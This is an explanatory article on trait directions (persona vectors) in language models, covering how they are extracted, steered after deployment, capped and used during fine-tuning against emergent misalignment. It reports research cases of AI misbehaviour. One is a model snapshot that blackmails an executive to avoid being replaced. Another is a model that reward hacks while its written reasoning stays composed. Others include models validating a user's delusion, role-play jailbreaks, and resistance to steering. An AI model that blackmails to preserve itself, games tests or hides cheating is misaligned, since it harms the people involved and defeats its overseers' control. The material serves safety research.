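# Steering language models along trait directions, during training and after deployment

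## What a trait direction is and how it is found

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model along which some trait of its behaviour grows stronger or weaker. The trait might be sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right) or a tendency to make things up. Many researchers call this vector a *persona vector*. In post-hoc steering, developers shift the internal state of a finished model along the direction while it generates text, usually away from an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, they push the model towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop pushing when training ends. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, there is less pressure on the model to learn it. Faults in the vector affect both methods.

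### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates an answer by predicting one token after another. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum of the original vector and the layers' contributions the residual stream, and its values at a given layer, for a given text, the activations.

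A model's weights are the stored numbers that define what each layer computes, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular text. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, changes the weights. Post-hoc steering changes only the activations.

Many behaviours correspond roughly to a straight line in a model's activation space, and moving the activations along that line changes the behaviour. There is no obvious reason why a trait like sycophancy should correspond to anything this simple in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which earlier researchers found such lines.

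### From word pairs to persona vectors

Image researchers were shifting activations along a "smile" direction by 2016. In language models, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) adjusted activations using a separate classifier. Subramani and colleagues (2022) found steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a new optimisation run for each vector.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found directions without optimisation. They ran a model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, scaled the difference, and added it to the activations of an unrelated prompt. With the "love" vector added, the model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection instead of an insult. They also tested a wedding vector in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1,600 numbers per token in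 its residual stream. At the best layer, over 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider area and applied its methods to honesty, power-seeking and other safety problems. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), splits the work into reading (locating a concept in the activations, as in extracting a trait direction) and control (using what was located to change the output, as in steering).

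A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) noted that the word-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they averaged the vectors from hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question answered once with A and once with B, where one letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. Because the two texts differed in a single token, subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancelled most of what was unrelated to the behaviour. They did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal.

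Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey introduced persona vectors in July 2025. Their version starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and uses free-form answers instead of answer letters. *PERSONA* (2026) automates much of the preparation by having a language model turn the description into opposed prompts, test questions and a scoring rubric. The vectors remained effective when other models, including small open ones, wrote the prompts.

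### Extraction step by step

The method for finding a trait direction varies little between papers. The example below uses the trait "evil", and its numbers come from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) and *Persona Matters* (2026). Both papers follow the protocol of Chen and colleagues.

1. The researchers write two kinds of system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message). One kind tells the model to be evil, the other tells it to be helpful or harmless. Each comes in five phrasings.
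2. They put 20 questions to the model under each phrasing, choosing questions that leave room for the trait. One asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to keep the money and return the empty wallet.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, meaning whether the text is fluent and makes sense. The researchers discard answers that fail. In *Persona Matters* an answer needs at least 50 on both scores.
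4. For each surviving answer they record the activations at a chosen layer and average them over the tokens of the response. This gives one vector per answer.
5. They average these vectors within each group and subtract the helpful mean from the evil mean.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give a formula for the last two steps that is equivalent to

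$$\mathbf{e}_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \mathbf{h}^{+}_l(q_i) - \mathbf{h}^{-}_l(q_i) \right]$$

where $q_i$ is one of $N$ questions, $\mathbf{h}^{+}_l(q_i)$ is the model's activation at layer $l$ under the evil prompt, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\mathbf{h}^{-}_l(q_i)$ is the same quantity under the helpful prompt. Averaging the differences question by question, as here, gives the same vector as subtracting one group's mean from the other's, and the literature calls the result a difference of means.

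The filter in step 3 matters because a model often ignores the instruction. If half the "evil" answers are polite refusals, the evil mean moves closer to the helpful mean, and the difference between them becomes harder to distinguish from noise. Subtracting the means removes whatever the two groups share, such as discussing a wallet in English. It keeps every systematic difference, which may include more than the trait. If the evil answers also happen to be shorter, the vector will partly represent brevity.

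### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and three questions survived the filter. Under the evil prompt the averaged activations are (3, 5), (5, 4) and (4, 6), with mean (4, 5). Under the helpful prompt they are (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The trait direction is

$$\mathbf{e} = (4, 5) - (1, 1) = (3, 4)$$

and its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

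Now the model produces a new answer with activation $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$. Its projection onto the direction measures how far along the direction it lies:

$$\frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert} = \frac{2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4}{5} = 2.0$$

The helpful mean projects to 1.4 and the evil mean to 6.4, so this answer is close to the helpful end. Projection alone does not change the model, so it is useful for monitoring.

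Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{e}$, where $\alpha$ is the coefficient. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation becomes (3.5, 3) and the projection rises from 2.0 to 4.5, about halfway between the two means. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the activation becomes (0.5, −1) and the projection falls to −0.5, well past the helpful mean and outside the range of the three helpful answers. Large coefficients, positive or negative, push activations outside their normal range and make the text worse.

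In both cases, the part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same only at the steered layer. Every later layer computes on the shifted vector, so a change meant for one trait can spread to others. A side effect is any change that steering causes in something other than its target trait.

### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

The formula yields a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to pick one. Panickssery and colleagues tried all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the effect peaked around layer 13 for every behaviour, and in the 13-billion version it usually peaked at layer 14 or 15. They also plotted the activations of refusing and non-refusing examples, and found that the two groups overlapped at layer 9 but were separate at layer 10. Other papers use similar depths. *Persona Matters* uses one layer for all traits, at about half the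 model's depth. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses layer 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28 in its three models.

Most of these researchers steer at a single layer, but it is also possible to steer at several layers or all of them. A push at layer 13 is still in the residual stream at layer 20, so pushes at the layers in between add to it, and a coefficient that has a mild effect at one layer can have an extreme effect when applied at thirty. Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues changed only the tokens after the user's prompt, while Ong and colleagues changed the prompt tokens too.

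Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale the vector differently. Kaczér and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means and settle on a coefficient of 5. Moskvoretskii and colleagues first scale the vector to length one, then multiply it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a coefficient of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation. Even on a normalised scale, the usable range varies widely between models. Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of coefficients that left the text intact, judged by limits on repetition and on how improbable the text was under the unsteered model. The range never exceeded ±0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, but lay between ±0.3 and ±0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the behaviour.

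Extracting a vector takes little compute. Kaczér and colleagues needed less than one GPU-hour for each. Searching for a good layer and coefficient takes more. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) puts an exhaustive sweep at about 10 GPU-hours per trait.

### Measuring the effect

The main measure is the trait score, a judge model's rating of how strongly a response shows the trait. The scale is usually 0 to 100, though Panickssery and colleagues used 1 to 10 and Ong and colleagues mostly used 1 to 4. Researchers report the score with steering minus the score without it.

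A trait score is hard to interpret without a coherence score. If steering is so strong that a model produces nonsense, the model will score low on sycophancy simply because it can no longer flatter anyone. Counting only coherent answers can also mislead. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) count a harmful answer only if it is also coherent. The rate of such answers first rose with steering strength and then fell as the text broke down, so the fall did not mean that the model had become safer.

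Many researchers check whether steering has reduced a model's capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each to two options, and measured the probability that the steered model gave to the correct one. This kind of test can miss damage that appears only in long answers.

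### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in trait directions comes from a discovery about fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security holes. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the models learned to do this, but they also began to suggest self-harm and voice racist and sexist views in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

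Kaczér and colleagues measured it in two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Each fine-tuning run used 5,400 examples from one of four fields, pairing innocent questions with subtly harmful answers. They then asked the model eight unrelated open-ended questions, each in three formats. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time.

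| Field of the training data | 7B after good answers | 7B after harmful answers | 32B after harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% | 4.18% |
| Legal | 0.33% | 25.29% | 40.83% |
| Medical | 0.00% | 19.75% | 35.42% |
| Security | 0.12% | 26.25% | 40.83% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The gap between good and harmful data is large in three of the four fields. It is smaller in code, where a third of the effect appears even when the training answers are good.

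Training a model on bad medical advice can change how it talks about everything else. One explanation is that the model forgets its good behaviour, which developers add late in training and which further training of almost any kind may wear away. The small effect of harmless data is consistent with this, but forgetting alone doesn't explain why harmful data has a much larger effect.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose argument Kaczér and colleagues summarise, argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment limited to one domain. Suppose training must make several thousand dangerous medical answers more probable. It could teach the model a conditional rule, to give dangerous answers to medical questions and behave as before elsewhere. Or it could make the model somewhat more malicious on all topics, which raises the probability of all those answers without needing a condition.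 Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable.

The persona account of Chen and colleagues adds that the model already has a direction for malice, which training can use. The best evidence on this point comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted vectors from successive snapshots of OLMo-3-7B during pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns from raw text. Working directions for evil and other traits appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the final chat model. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and those of the original model on the same prompts, and added that difference to the original. The original then complied with harmful requests in many unrelated categories, so adding a single vector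 at each layer can reproduce much of the damage. This does not rule out forgetting as an explanation, since a vector that undid safety training would have a similar effect. The explanations may all be partly right. Preventative steering depends mostly on the persona account, and Kaczér and colleagues tested this method against other defences on these same datasets.

### Where a direction falls short

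A trait direction is an average over a model's answers to a particular set of prompts, so it depends on which answers those prompts produce. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the "evil" answers behind their vectors into four types from the psychology of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm from pride and harm for an ideal were rare at every stage of training, which the researchers attribute partly to the wording of their prompts. A developer who subtracts this vector is therefore working mainly against harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure. It is not known whether subtracting it would do much about a model that harms people for a cause.

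They also extracted the evil vector from three styles of text (description, dialogue and narration) and tested each vector on all three. The average gains were similar, between 9.9 and 12.8 points on the 100-point scale, from a baseline of 1.6. The standard deviation across individual answers was larger, about 18 to 35 points, so steering moved some answers a great deal and many others hardly at all.

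Researchers cannot find a working direction for some behaviours. Ong and colleagues studied the side effects of steering across 67 behaviours. They accepted a direction only if steering along it significantly moved that behaviour's judged score the intended way in at least one type of conversation, and never significantly moved it the opposite way. They found acceptable directions for 52 of the behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

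Extraction can also fail at the first step, prompting the model to show the trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it refused, which left no evil answers to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the same model did work on the original, so the direction existed even though the standard method could not find it. Of the 53 traits they tested, steering could amplify 28 in Qwen3-8B but only 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the rest were traits such as empathy, which the models already showed strongly and whose scores therefore had little room to rise. The researchers only added the vectors and did not test whether subtracting them would have an effect.

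The judge is a weak point throughout because it is used both to select the answers that define the direction and to score the result. If it scores bluntness as malice, the same error enters both steps. Ong and colleagues had a second model from another family re-score a subset of answers, and the two rankings correlated at 0.93. One author also rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the pass mark of 0.70 that the team had set in advance. With one rater and 20 test items per behaviour, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that two models' scores for a trait can match each other and still differ from a person's. Kaczér and colleagues re-scored part of their results with a stronger judge and found that the absolute scores changed but the ranking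 of methods did not, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

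## Steering a finished model while it generates text

Post-hoc steering takes only a short piece of code that runs alongside the model, and removing that code restores the model's original behavior. The method requires access to the model's internals, so with a closed model, only the developer can use it.

### One generation step

Suppose a user pastes in a weak poem and asks whether it is ready for a publisher. The model has written "Your poem is" so far, and the developer wants a less sycophantic answer. The model produces the next token as follows.

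1. The vector for the last token, "is", passes through the lower layers, which add information from the earlier tokens, including the poem. At the steered layer, say layer 13, its activation is $\mathbf{h}$.
2. The code subtracts the sycophancy direction, multiplied by the coefficient.
3. The remaining layers compute on the shifted activation.
4. The model turns the output of the last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the steering works, "brilliant" has lost probability and words like "promising" or "uneven" have gained some.
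5. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The new token gets the same subtraction.

Step 2 uses the steering formula from the previous section, with a minus sign and with the direction scaled to length one:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}} = \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert}$$

The projection onto the direction therefore falls by exactly $\alpha$.

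The effect of steering builds up over an answer, because each new token depends on both the shifted activations of earlier tokens and the words already generated. For example, an answer that starts with "uneven" is easier to continue frankly than one that starts with "brilliant".

The developer also has to decide whether to steer the tokens of the prompt, which can make a large difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a system prompt that described a mistake it had made and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. A judge model scored the unsteered model's honesty at 24 out of 100. Steering only the answer towards honesty raised the score to 38, while steering both the prompt and the answer raised it to 75. The researchers suspect that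 changing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts its answer. Steering changed the time per token by no more than about 1%.

### Subtraction, ablation and capping

Constant subtraction shifts the activation at every token by the same amount. If the coefficient is 4, an activation that projects to 4 on the sycophancy direction moves to 0, as intended, but an activation at 0, where the trait was absent, moves to −4. Most tokens in ordinary use are of the second kind, because most of what a model writes is text like code, dates and recipes. The model may never reach −4 on its own, in which case its later layers were not trained to handle such an input.

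Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{e}})\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

Arditi and colleagues (2024) used ablation to study refusal. The size of the change it makes depends on the token, so an activation with a projection of 4 moves to 0 and one already at 0 does not change. However, zero may not be a neutral value. In the two-dimensional example above, the helpful answers had an average projection of 1.4, so ablation would shift even a typical helpful answer. It would also push an activation at −2 up to 0, towards the trait.

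Capping sets a limit $\tau$ and acts only on activations beyond it. For an unwanted trait the limit is a ceiling:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \max(\mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{e}} - \tau,\ 0)\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

With a ceiling of 1, the three methods compare like this:

| Projection before | After subtracting 4 | After ablation | After capping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
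| 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −6 | 0 | −2 |

Capping does not change the last three rows. But the developer has to know the normal range of the projection, and capping does not reduce the trait in an answer whose projection is just under the ceiling.

Herbster and colleagues built two other methods that act only past a threshold. They trained a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations, which gave them a direction (nearly the same as the difference of means, in Llama) and a boundary between the groups. Both methods leave tokens on the honest side unchanged. The first moves every token on the dishonest side to a fixed target, and the second reflects each one across the boundary. If the boundary is at 3 and the target is at 6, a token at 1 moves to 6 under the first method and to 5 under the second. A token at 2.9 also moves to 6 under the first method,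 but only to 3.1 under the second.

Both methods change only some tokens, but at the settings that worked best they change those tokens a lot. The target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the honest mean (measured on averaged answers, which vary less than single tokens). The mirror method used a coefficient of 4, which moves a token that is one unit below the boundary to seven units above it.

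Selectivity still helped in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues steered the model towards compassion through ten turns with a simulated user in distress. Under constant steering, coherence declined over the conversation, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%. Under the mirror method both stayed stable. The target method depends heavily on its threshold, which caused a different problem in Llama. Many neutral tokens, such as those in general-knowledge questions, fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method moved them too, and the model's MMLU score fell by about 16 points.

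### Capping on the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced capping in *The Assistant Axis*. They were looking for a direction that represents a model's whole default character. They told three open models to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the model answering as itself minus the mean of the role vectors. Roles such as consultant and analyst lie near the Assistant end, and ghost, bard and hermit lie near the other.

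Being like the Assistant is desirable, so here the cap is a floor. The formula above uses min instead of max, which raises any projection below $\tau$ to $\tau$. To set the floor, Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 answers, some in a role and some not, and tried several percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. They report that it is also close to the average projection of the model's ordinary answers, so a fair number of ordinary tokens presumably fall slightly below the floor and get a small push. Capping helped only when they applied it at several layers at once. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

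They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Each told the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without the character did so at most 4.5% of the time. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks.

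That is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining. But the reduction is relative, so on baselines like these, a 60% cut still leaves roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working, and an attacker can try more than one. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, which tends to inflate the measured effect.

Conversations without a jailbreak can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a simulated user. The models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, a user came to believe they were awakening an AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something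 real." When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, the model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped model acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are only a handful of cases with simulated users, and the later user messages in the replays had been written in reply to the uncapped model.

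The axis measures distance from the default character, which is only loosely related to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The projection onto the axis after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second (absolute values of 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Capping may therefore restrain some harmless role-play as well as harmful role-play.

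A cap also has to suit the text it is applied to. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's default state in different languages with the floor calculated from English, and found that the English thresholds do not transfer. If a language's ordinary answers lie below the English floor, capping shifts them all the time, much as constant steering would. If they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

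### Steering as a repair for emergent misalignment

Herbster and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which produced emergent misalignment. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the honesty direction they had extracted from the original model.

| | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
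| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The steered model was more honest on this measure than the original model, but it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged more than honesty, which makes some sense because a model can sincerely recommend something dangerous. Steering with a direction for misalignment itself might work better. Soligo and colleagues (2025), cited by Herbster and colleagues, found that one such direction could induce or remove misalignment, and that different fine-tuning datasets led to similar directions.

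The experiment is useful in practice because a developer can extract a direction from a trusted model and use it on later versions. Herbster and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Their result does not quite establish that, because steering could still have worked if the direction had rotated partway.

The same vector also worked outside the researchers' own test questions. On MASK, it raised the original Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. The researchers also used it in a version of the game Among Us, in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. The target method harmed capability under honesty steering in this model, so some of the impostors'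 defeats may be due to worse play, which makes 80% the safer figure for the effect of honesty. The researchers nevertheless credit honesty for the whole change, on the grounds that steering did not measurably harm capability.

Other researchers have had less success with steering. Herbster and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that simple prompting beat steering, and Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that steering cut dishonesty on MASK by 15%. Herbster and colleagues report a cut of about 60% in their own work, and they attribute the difference to better training examples for the direction and a more careful choice of layer. If they are right, a weak steering result may be due more to a poor vector than to a limit of the method.

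### The "calm" and "desperate" directions in Claude

Most steering research uses open models, but Anthropic has steered one of its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic researchers Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for emotion concepts and tested them in situations where the model sometimes misbehaves. In one fictional scenario, the model learns from emails that a company is about to replace it and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. According to IT Brief, a technology news site, an early, unreleased snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate and adding the "calm" direction lowered it, though IT Brief does not give the steered rates.

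The two directions had the same effects on reward hacking, or passing a test by a trick instead of doing the task. According to The Decoder, which covers AI news, reducing "calm" filled the model's text with capital letters and outbursts, while increasing "desperate" sometimes made it cheat even though its written reasoning stayed methodical and composed. A developer who monitored only the text would have missed the change in the "desperate" case, so projecting the model's activations onto that direction could be a useful second check.

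It is less clear what these directions represent. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted them from stories whose writers were not allowed to name the emotion, to capture the concept rather than the word. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether that is enough. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that often appear near it. Simple averages of word vectors, with no language model, reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded from such texts. This criticism does not address the steering results, which show that the directions change behaviour. But the evidence from the stories cannot settle whether the directions encode an emotion concept or a cluster of associated vocabulary.

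### How the push changes the answer

A vector added at a middle layer goes through many further computations before it affects the next word. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced these computations for the refusal direction in three small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse almost all of 100 harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with 80% to 85% of 100 harmful ones.

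Each layer consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and values, which are the information it takes.

The researchers ran each model with and without steering on the same text. For every connection between components, they estimated how far replacing the unsteered signal with the steered one would shift the next token towards the steered answer. They then kept the steered signals in only the most important connections and used the unsteered signals in the rest. Keeping about 10% of the connections steered recovered 85% of steering's effect.

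Next they froze the attention scores by recording them in an unsteered run and reusing them in the steered run, so that steering could change anything except which tokens the heads attended to. This weakened steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64%. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the direction normally made the model comply with 80% of harmful requests, compared with 74% when the scores were frozen and 6% when the values were frozen. Steering therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass along, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they attend to. Shielding the MLPs from the vector's direct effect also weakened steering, by about 45%.

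Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference-of-means vector with vectors from two kinds of training. The vectors were not very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but they acted through largely the same connections, with an overlap of around 90% or more. A vector also kept most of its effect when the researchers set 85% to 96% of its entries to zero. So two teams can extract rather different vectors for a trait and still get the same behaviour, and much of any one vector may be irrelevant to its purpose. Irrelevant entries could plausibly cause side effects, although this experiment did not test that.

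These findings all come from a single concept that responds unusually well to steering. Steering sycophancy or a tendency to make things up may not work the same way.

### Wrong layers and excessive coefficients

The best layer to steer in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering worked best at layer 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, about a third of the way through, and at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, halfway through. Steering at the first and last layers worked badly in both models. Lu and colleagues got their best results from capping at roughly 70% to 90% of a model's depth, but they used a different direction and method, so the findings do not contradict each other. A developer has to run a new search for each combination of model, direction and method.

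The margin for error in choosing a layer and coefficient can be very small. Constant steering towards compassion in Llama worked best at layer 29, and beyond layer 30 high coefficients badly damaged coherence. At layer 29, raising the coefficient from 2 to 4 increased the average answer from a few hundred tokens to about 1,000. The target and mirror methods worked over a wider range of settings. This may be a better reason to use them than their peak scores, several of which constant steering matched or beat.

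Steering that strengthens a trait at moderate levels can produce a different kind of behavior when it is much stronger. When Lu and colleagues steered models moderately away from the Assistant, the models took on their assigned roles more completely. When asked where it came from, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Under much stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to a mystical, theatrical style that had little to do with the assigned role.

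Steering fails on some prompts even at a good layer and a sensible strength. Cheng and colleagues still got refusals on 15% to 20% of harmful requests after subtracting the refusal direction. The honesty direction helped a lot on MASK questions about known facts, but less on those about statistics. The tracing experiment cannot explain these failures because Cheng and colleagues traced only prompts where steering had changed the answer.

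### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also start to follow the steering and then return to the question it was asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a large number of more interpretable features. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

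The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in fewer than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. Only one large model showed the behaviour, so the cause might be its size, architecture or training. The count also excludes answers in which a model returned to the subject without announcing it.

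The model seems to restart mostly in reaction to the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about half for the steered model. Having on-topic text to continue from explained only about half of the improvement after a restart. The team also found 26 features associated with self-correction, and switching them off reduced restarts by a quarter.

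A spontaneous recovery rate of 3.8% would not ruin a safety measure, but a simple instruction can raise it. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, just below the team's standard level, because stronger steering left the text too broken to repair. Developers who want to preserve coherence will also tend to use moderate strengths.

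These experiments steered models towards irrelevant subjects, so the mistake is obvious in the text. A model steered away from sycophancy still answers on topic, so the steering may not trigger a correction. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could interfere with beneficial steering, because the model cannot distinguish it from an attack.

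## Steering during fine-tuning so that the trait is not learned

To keep a model from becoming malicious, a developer can use preventative steering, which adds a vector that makes the model more malicious while it is being trained. Training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong, so if the vector already makes malicious training answers likely, those answers change the weights less.

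During fine-tuning, the developer adds the direction to the activations, just as in post-hoc steering towards a trait. Afterwards, the developer stops adding it but keeps the fine-tuned weights.

### One training step

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 question-and-answer pairs with malicious answers. In one pair, a user asks for psychological techniques that make people more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting people and isolating them from anyone who disagrees. With preventative steering, a training step on this example works as follows.

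1. **Forward pass.** The model reads the question and answer, and at each position it predicts the next token from the ones before it. At the output of layer 20 of 28, the code adds the evil direction, multiplied by 2, to the activation of every token. The last eight layers compute on the shifted activations.
2. **Loss.** The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave "gaslight" a probability of 0.01 without the vector and 0.2 with it. That token's loss would fall from 4.6 to 1.6.
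3. **Backward pass.** The training software calculates how the loss would change if each trainable weight changed slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. The vector itself stays fixed, but it has changed the model's predictions and therefore the slopes.
4. **Weight update.** Each trainable weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Grant and colleagues train only adapters, small matrices that they add to the model while its original weights stay fixed.

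The next batch of 32 examples goes through the same steps with the same vector. Three passes through the data take about 440 updates and about 15 minutes on one high-end GPU. After the last update, the developer deletes the code that adds the vector. The deployed model then runs normally, with no vector to subtract.

### A one-dimensional illustration

Kaczér and colleagues describe the added vector as cancelling the pressure from misaligned training data. A toy model with a single number illustrates the arithmetic, but real networks differ from it in important ways.

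Let $t$ be the trait level of the training answers, $w$ the level that the weights produce, and $a$ the amount that steering adds. During training the model's output is $w + a$, and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + a - t)^2$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $w + a - t$, so an update with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(t - a - w)$$

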